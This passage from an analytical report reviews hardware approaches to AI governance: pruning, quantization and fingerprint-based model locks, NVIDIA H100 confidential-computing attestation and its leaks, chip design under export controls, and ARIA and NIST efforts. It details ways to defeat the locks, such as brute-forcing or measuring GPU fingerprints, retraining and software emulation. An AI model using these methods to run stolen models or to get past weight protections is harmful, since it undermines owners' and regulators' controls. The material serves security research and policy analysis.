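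Their main concern was intellectual property. They also presented the locks as a governance tool, for example to keep safety-critical models on authenticated machines. But their 48 references include none of the think-tank reports on hardware mechanisms, and the preprint came out in May 2024, before the July agenda and the August workshop.

Hardware researchers had worked on this problem for years. In 2020, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava published a method for training a neural network so that it works properly only with a secret key stored in a trusted chip. The method had a commercial purpose. Ankur Srivastava later co-wrote the workshop agenda with O'Gara, so CAIS had invited at least one professor who already knew how to tie AI models to hardware.

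### Soft locks

A soft lock lets a stolen model run on the wrong chip, but slowly or badly. One version exploits pruning, in which a developer sets a model's least important weights to zero. Some chips can skip the zeros and so run a pruned model faster. If a company expects a thief to prune its model, it can train the model to fail when pruned. Clifford and colleagues did this by minimising:

total loss = L(*p*₁) + λ × (ε − L(*p*₂))²

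L measures how wrong the model's answers are, *p*₁ is the permitted amount of pruning, and *p*₂ is the forbidden amount. The first term rewards good answers from the permitted version. The second pushes the forbidden version's loss towards ε. They set ε to 5 and λ to 1. With the usual loss function for classifiers, a loss of 5 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7%.

A similar lock targets quantization, which stores each weight in a less precise number format. These are results for ResNet18, a small image classifier:

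| Forbidden change | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Prune 5% of the weights | 89% | 22% |
| Prune 25% | 93% | 10% |
| Prune 50% | 93% | 10% |
| 32-bit to 8-bit floating point | 90% | 25% |
| 16-bit floating point to 8-bit integers | 90% | 28% |
| 8-bit integers to 8-bit floating point | 47% | 41% |

The pruning tests used ten kinds of image, so 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. Without a lock, pruning a quarter of the weights barely reduced this model's accuracy. In the last row, the training failed because the two formats were too similar for it to separate, and it ruined the model for legitimate users too.

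A thief with suitable data can try to remove the lock by retraining the model. When the lock targeted 50% pruning, about five passes through the data recovered most of the accuracy, but locks targeting 5% and 25% resisted retraining better. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less computation than retraining, and it also restored a lot of accuracy in some tests.

The thief could also leave the model as it is and imitate the missing hardware feature in software. For a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, this took nearly twice as long as using the feature. That might deter a business with thin margins, but a state that wanted the model could use twice as many chips.

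### Hard locks

A hard lock is meant to make the stolen model completely useless. It works in three steps:

1. A program measures some property of the approved chip and turns the result into a fingerprint.
2. The model's owner scrambles the weights, with the fingerprint as the key.
3. Whenever the approved chip loads the model, it measures itself again and unscrambles the weights in memory.

With the right fingerprint, ResNet18 kept its accuracy of 95.4%. With any other, it fell to 10%.

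Standard encryption would work for the second step, but it lets an attacker recognize a wrong key from simple statistics, without running the model. A trained model's weights mostly cluster around an average, whereas weights decrypted with the wrong key are spread evenly over all possible values.

To prevent this, Clifford and colleagues replaced each weight with the share of weights smaller than it, which spreads the values evenly, and encrypted the result. If an attacker guesses the wrong key, reversing the replacement still produces numbers that look like ordinary weights, so the attacker has to test the model on real data to check the guess. Their first version assumed that the weights followed a bell curve, which broke the model. The computer rounded the most extreme shares to 0 or 1, and reversing the replacement turned these into infinite weights. They fixed this by using a lookup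 table of the model's actual weights.

The fingerprint is often the weak point. The simplest one is a count of the clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Clifford and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds of processor time per guess, so an attacker could try every value in about 16 days on one processor, or 23 minutes on 1,000. Each guess would take longer with a larger model.

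An attacker may not need to guess, because GPUs of the same type generally share this fingerprint and anyone who rents an H100 for an hour can measure it. Clifford and colleagues list the values for many common GPUs. On one H100 model, the fingerprint also changed between two versions of the supporting software, so an update could lock out a legitimate user.

A second fingerprint uses rounding errors in the chip's arithmetic. Like the similar fingerprint in the telemetry preprint by Monfared and colleagues, it has difficulty telling identical GPUs apart. The strongest option is a physical unclonable function (PUF) that reads the random state of a GPU's memory at power-on. It can identify a single chip and provide more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. That figure comes from a 2015 study by other researchers, and the system would have to correct errors in the readings.

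### What the locks could do for a regulator

Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model but not an approved chip. They exclude attackers who have physical access to the approved hardware or can carry out sophisticated side-channel attacks. In the earlier treaty example, State A owns the chips and has both capabilities. It could load a locked model on an approved machine and try to copy the unscrambled weights from memory.

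The locks also control where a finished model runs, so they couldn't limit what A trains. They would be more useful against a smaller threat, such as a customer who passes a leaked model to someone with different hardware. Even then, Clifford and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around every lock they describe. They recommend combining the locks with encryption and secure hardware.

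### Inside Nvidia's confidential computing

Reuel and colleagues had called for independent tests of the trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AI chips. One of the most detailed studies came from researchers interested in cloud security: Zhongshu Gu of IBM Research, five IBM colleagues and two researchers at Ohio State University. They released it in July 2025 as "NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified", and MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference, published it in 2026 as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Because MLSys is not a security or architecture venue, the study ranks on the scale with measurements in preprints, which is slightly too low for a paper that referees accepted.

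Academics had been designing TEEs for GPUs since at least 2018, when a group proposed Graviton. It required changes to the GPU's command processor, and because Nvidia's GPUs are proprietary, the group could test it only in emulation. Nvidia later built its own TEE into the H100. Gu and colleagues used patents, open-source drivers and the messages passing between the software and the chip to work out how it operates.

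One result is a fuller account of how an H100 proves its identity:

1. During manufacture, a unique secret key goes into fuses on the chip.
2. At start-up, the chip checks the signatures on its firmware. It combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports.
3. The chip signs a report containing 64 records, with hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration.
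4. The verifier traces the chip's certificates back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked. It then compares the hashes with reference values from another Nvidia service.

This partly answers the doubt about whether TEEs would be useful for governance. A regulator can learn which chip produced a report and which firmware it was running, but would need other evidence to learn what the chip was training, because a hash of the firmware doesn't show that. The verifier also depends on Nvidia for the chip's identity, the list of revoked certificates and the correct hashes.

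### Leaks around the edges

Gu and colleagues then looked for ways the host computer could still spy on the GPU or interfere with it. They tried to read about 4.2 million addresses that lead to the H100's control registers. With the protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned usable values. With it on, 0.02% did, or 1,042 addresses. Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those 1,042 matter. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain them.

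They also traced six routes that data takes between the protected parts of the processor and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the contents of each message but leaves most of the surrounding information readable. So a hostile host can see which operations are running, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. On another route, larger transfers took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size. They couldn't judge the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs, because important parts of its software are closed-source.

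None of this exposed a customer's model or data. The team reported its findings to Nvidia and suggested fixes, such as encrypting the surrounding information too. The study gives later attackers and defenders a much better understanding of how the TEE works, but it doesn't prove that the TEE is secure.

The threat model is again that of a cloud customer. It includes a host who controls the software, intercepts traffic or removes the GPU from the machine. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, partly because they would probably destroy the chip. Losing the chip would matter a lot to a thief who had one GPU with valuable data on it, but a state that owned 10,000 could ruin a few dozen while learning how to carry out the attack.

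Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time, because their system did not support confidential computing across several. The newer system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* supports this. Its GPUs release session keys only after checks on both the processor and the GPU succeed. A similar security study of the newer system would be more relevant to rules on large training runs.

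*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reported that someone with physical access to the machine could break the protections of current server TEEs. It presented this as a problem for cloud users.

### Designing chips around export rules

One refereed architecture paper did focus on AI policy. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) is a study of how US export controls affect chip design. Ning and Wentzlaff presented it at ISCA, a leading computer-architecture conference, and described it as the first study of its kind.

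The controls limit a chip's total processing performance, the bandwidth of its connections and its performance density, which is total performance divided by chip area. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the density limit closed a loophole for small chips that were as efficient as the most powerful ones.

Suppose the limit is 6 points per square millimetre. A chip with 3,200 points and an area of 400 square millimetres scores 8 and fails. If the designer spreads the same circuits over 600 square millimetres, the chip scores 5.3 and passes. The larger chip costs more to make but is just as useful for AI.

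Ning and Wentzlaff searched for the best chip designs that the rules still allowed. Compared with a restricted chip, their designs were 4% better at processing a language model's prompt and 27% better at generating the answer. The gain was probably larger for generation because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and limits on processing performance do not directly restrict that speed.

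They then proposed writing the rules in terms of a chip's architecture. For instance, a government could define a gaming chip by features that make it inherently poor at AI rather than by whether the manufacturer markets it for data centres. Adding architectural limits to the existing measures also made a chip's real performance easier to predict. Among chips that met the same rule, the spread in performance was up to 42.4 times narrower than under a limit on theoretical computing power alone.

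This is peer-reviewed hardware work with a policy motive, which makes it the closest match to what the recruiters wanted. But it concerns a different kind of rule, under which an export official checks a chip's specifications before the sale, so the design doesn't have to withstand years of attack by the chip's owner. Architects can also compare designs in computer models, without access to Nvidia's firmware or a lab of expensive GPUs.

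### Egan's appeal to security researchers

In August 2025, at USENIX Security in Seattle, Shannon Egan asked security specialists for much of the same help that the governance agendas had requested. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan (2025) said that chip vendors and cloud providers were developing protections for AI with little input from the wider security community. Egan called for faster remote attestation, better key management, secure links between chips, and protection for the chips' memory.

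Egan argued on commercial grounds that companies would use AI for more purposes if they could trust the hardware, provided that the protections didn't slow it down much or require them to rewrite their software. A regulator could use all of these improvements, but the talk's abstract doesn't mention regulators, treaties, or enclosures that keep out the hardware's owner.

Egan worked at Deep Science Ventures and was also an "R&D Creator" with ARIA, the British research agency, which uses the term for researchers it funds (*Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute*, 2024). It is unclear what Egan's ARIA project was, so the talk is not good evidence that ARIA was paying for trusted AI hardware.

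### ARIA's money for secure hardware

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents, programs that act for their users, deal with one another securely. ARIA told applicants that hardware-security research was eligible and that it was interested in tamper-resistant hardware, including entirely new methods. The first call, in February 2026, offered £100,000 to £3 million for projects of 3 to 18 months, and the programme now takes applications on a rolling basis.

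The budget is many times larger than SFF's FlexHEG round, but it also pays for software, theory and competition prizes. It is unclear how much has gone to hardware, or whether any of it concerns AI chips.

The programme's main purpose is to support agreements between agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), which explains the programme's reasoning, includes the example of a lender that can prove it has deleted an applicant's financial history. This resembles Baker's proposal at the AViD workshop for a chip that would prove it had erased its memory.

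ARIA considers secure hardware practical today but less trustworthy than advanced cryptography. It therefore recommends hardware for lower-stakes agreements, and cryptography for higher-stakes ones if the task is small or can tolerate a long delay. A treaty on AI training has very high stakes, and training a large model doesn't meet either condition. By ARIA's reasoning, neither tool is ready for that use, which is a good argument for funding better hardware.

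ARIA is only partly outside these efforts, because it commissioned the April 2025 FlexHEG study. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that study, also wrote a report in a personal capacity for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in August 2025. She argued that hardware-based verification could help AI spread faster as well as limit its misuse.

### The NIST workshop

In January 2024, CNAS recommended that the US standards agency NIST lead a working group on secure AI chips. Two years later, NIST brought together people from industry, universities and government for a one-day workshop on hardware security, though with broader aims. In its invitation, NIST (2025) mentioned defence systems, critical infrastructure and disruptions to the chip supply, and promised to start work on a security framework covering how companies develop semiconductors.

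The agenda from NIST (2026) had three AI-themed talks: Marc Witteman of Keysight on hardware attacks against AI inference chips, Jeremy Muldavin of Cadence on AI provenance and traceability, and Reed Hinkel of Synopsys on hardware security "for an AI World". It did not list checking compliance with AI rules or agreements as a topic, and no session title refers to governance, though somebody may have raised it in the breakout session on emerging threats.

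According to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), the participants' priorities included guidance for AI hardware, cryptographic identities for components, and attestation. They also wanted better verification, meaning testing chips for flaws, sometimes with AI.

Common standards for identities and attestation would save a regulator a lot of work, especially if governments required them in the chips they buy. But supply-chain security mainly protects the buyer from a fake or compromised chip, whereas under a treaty the buyer may be the attacker.
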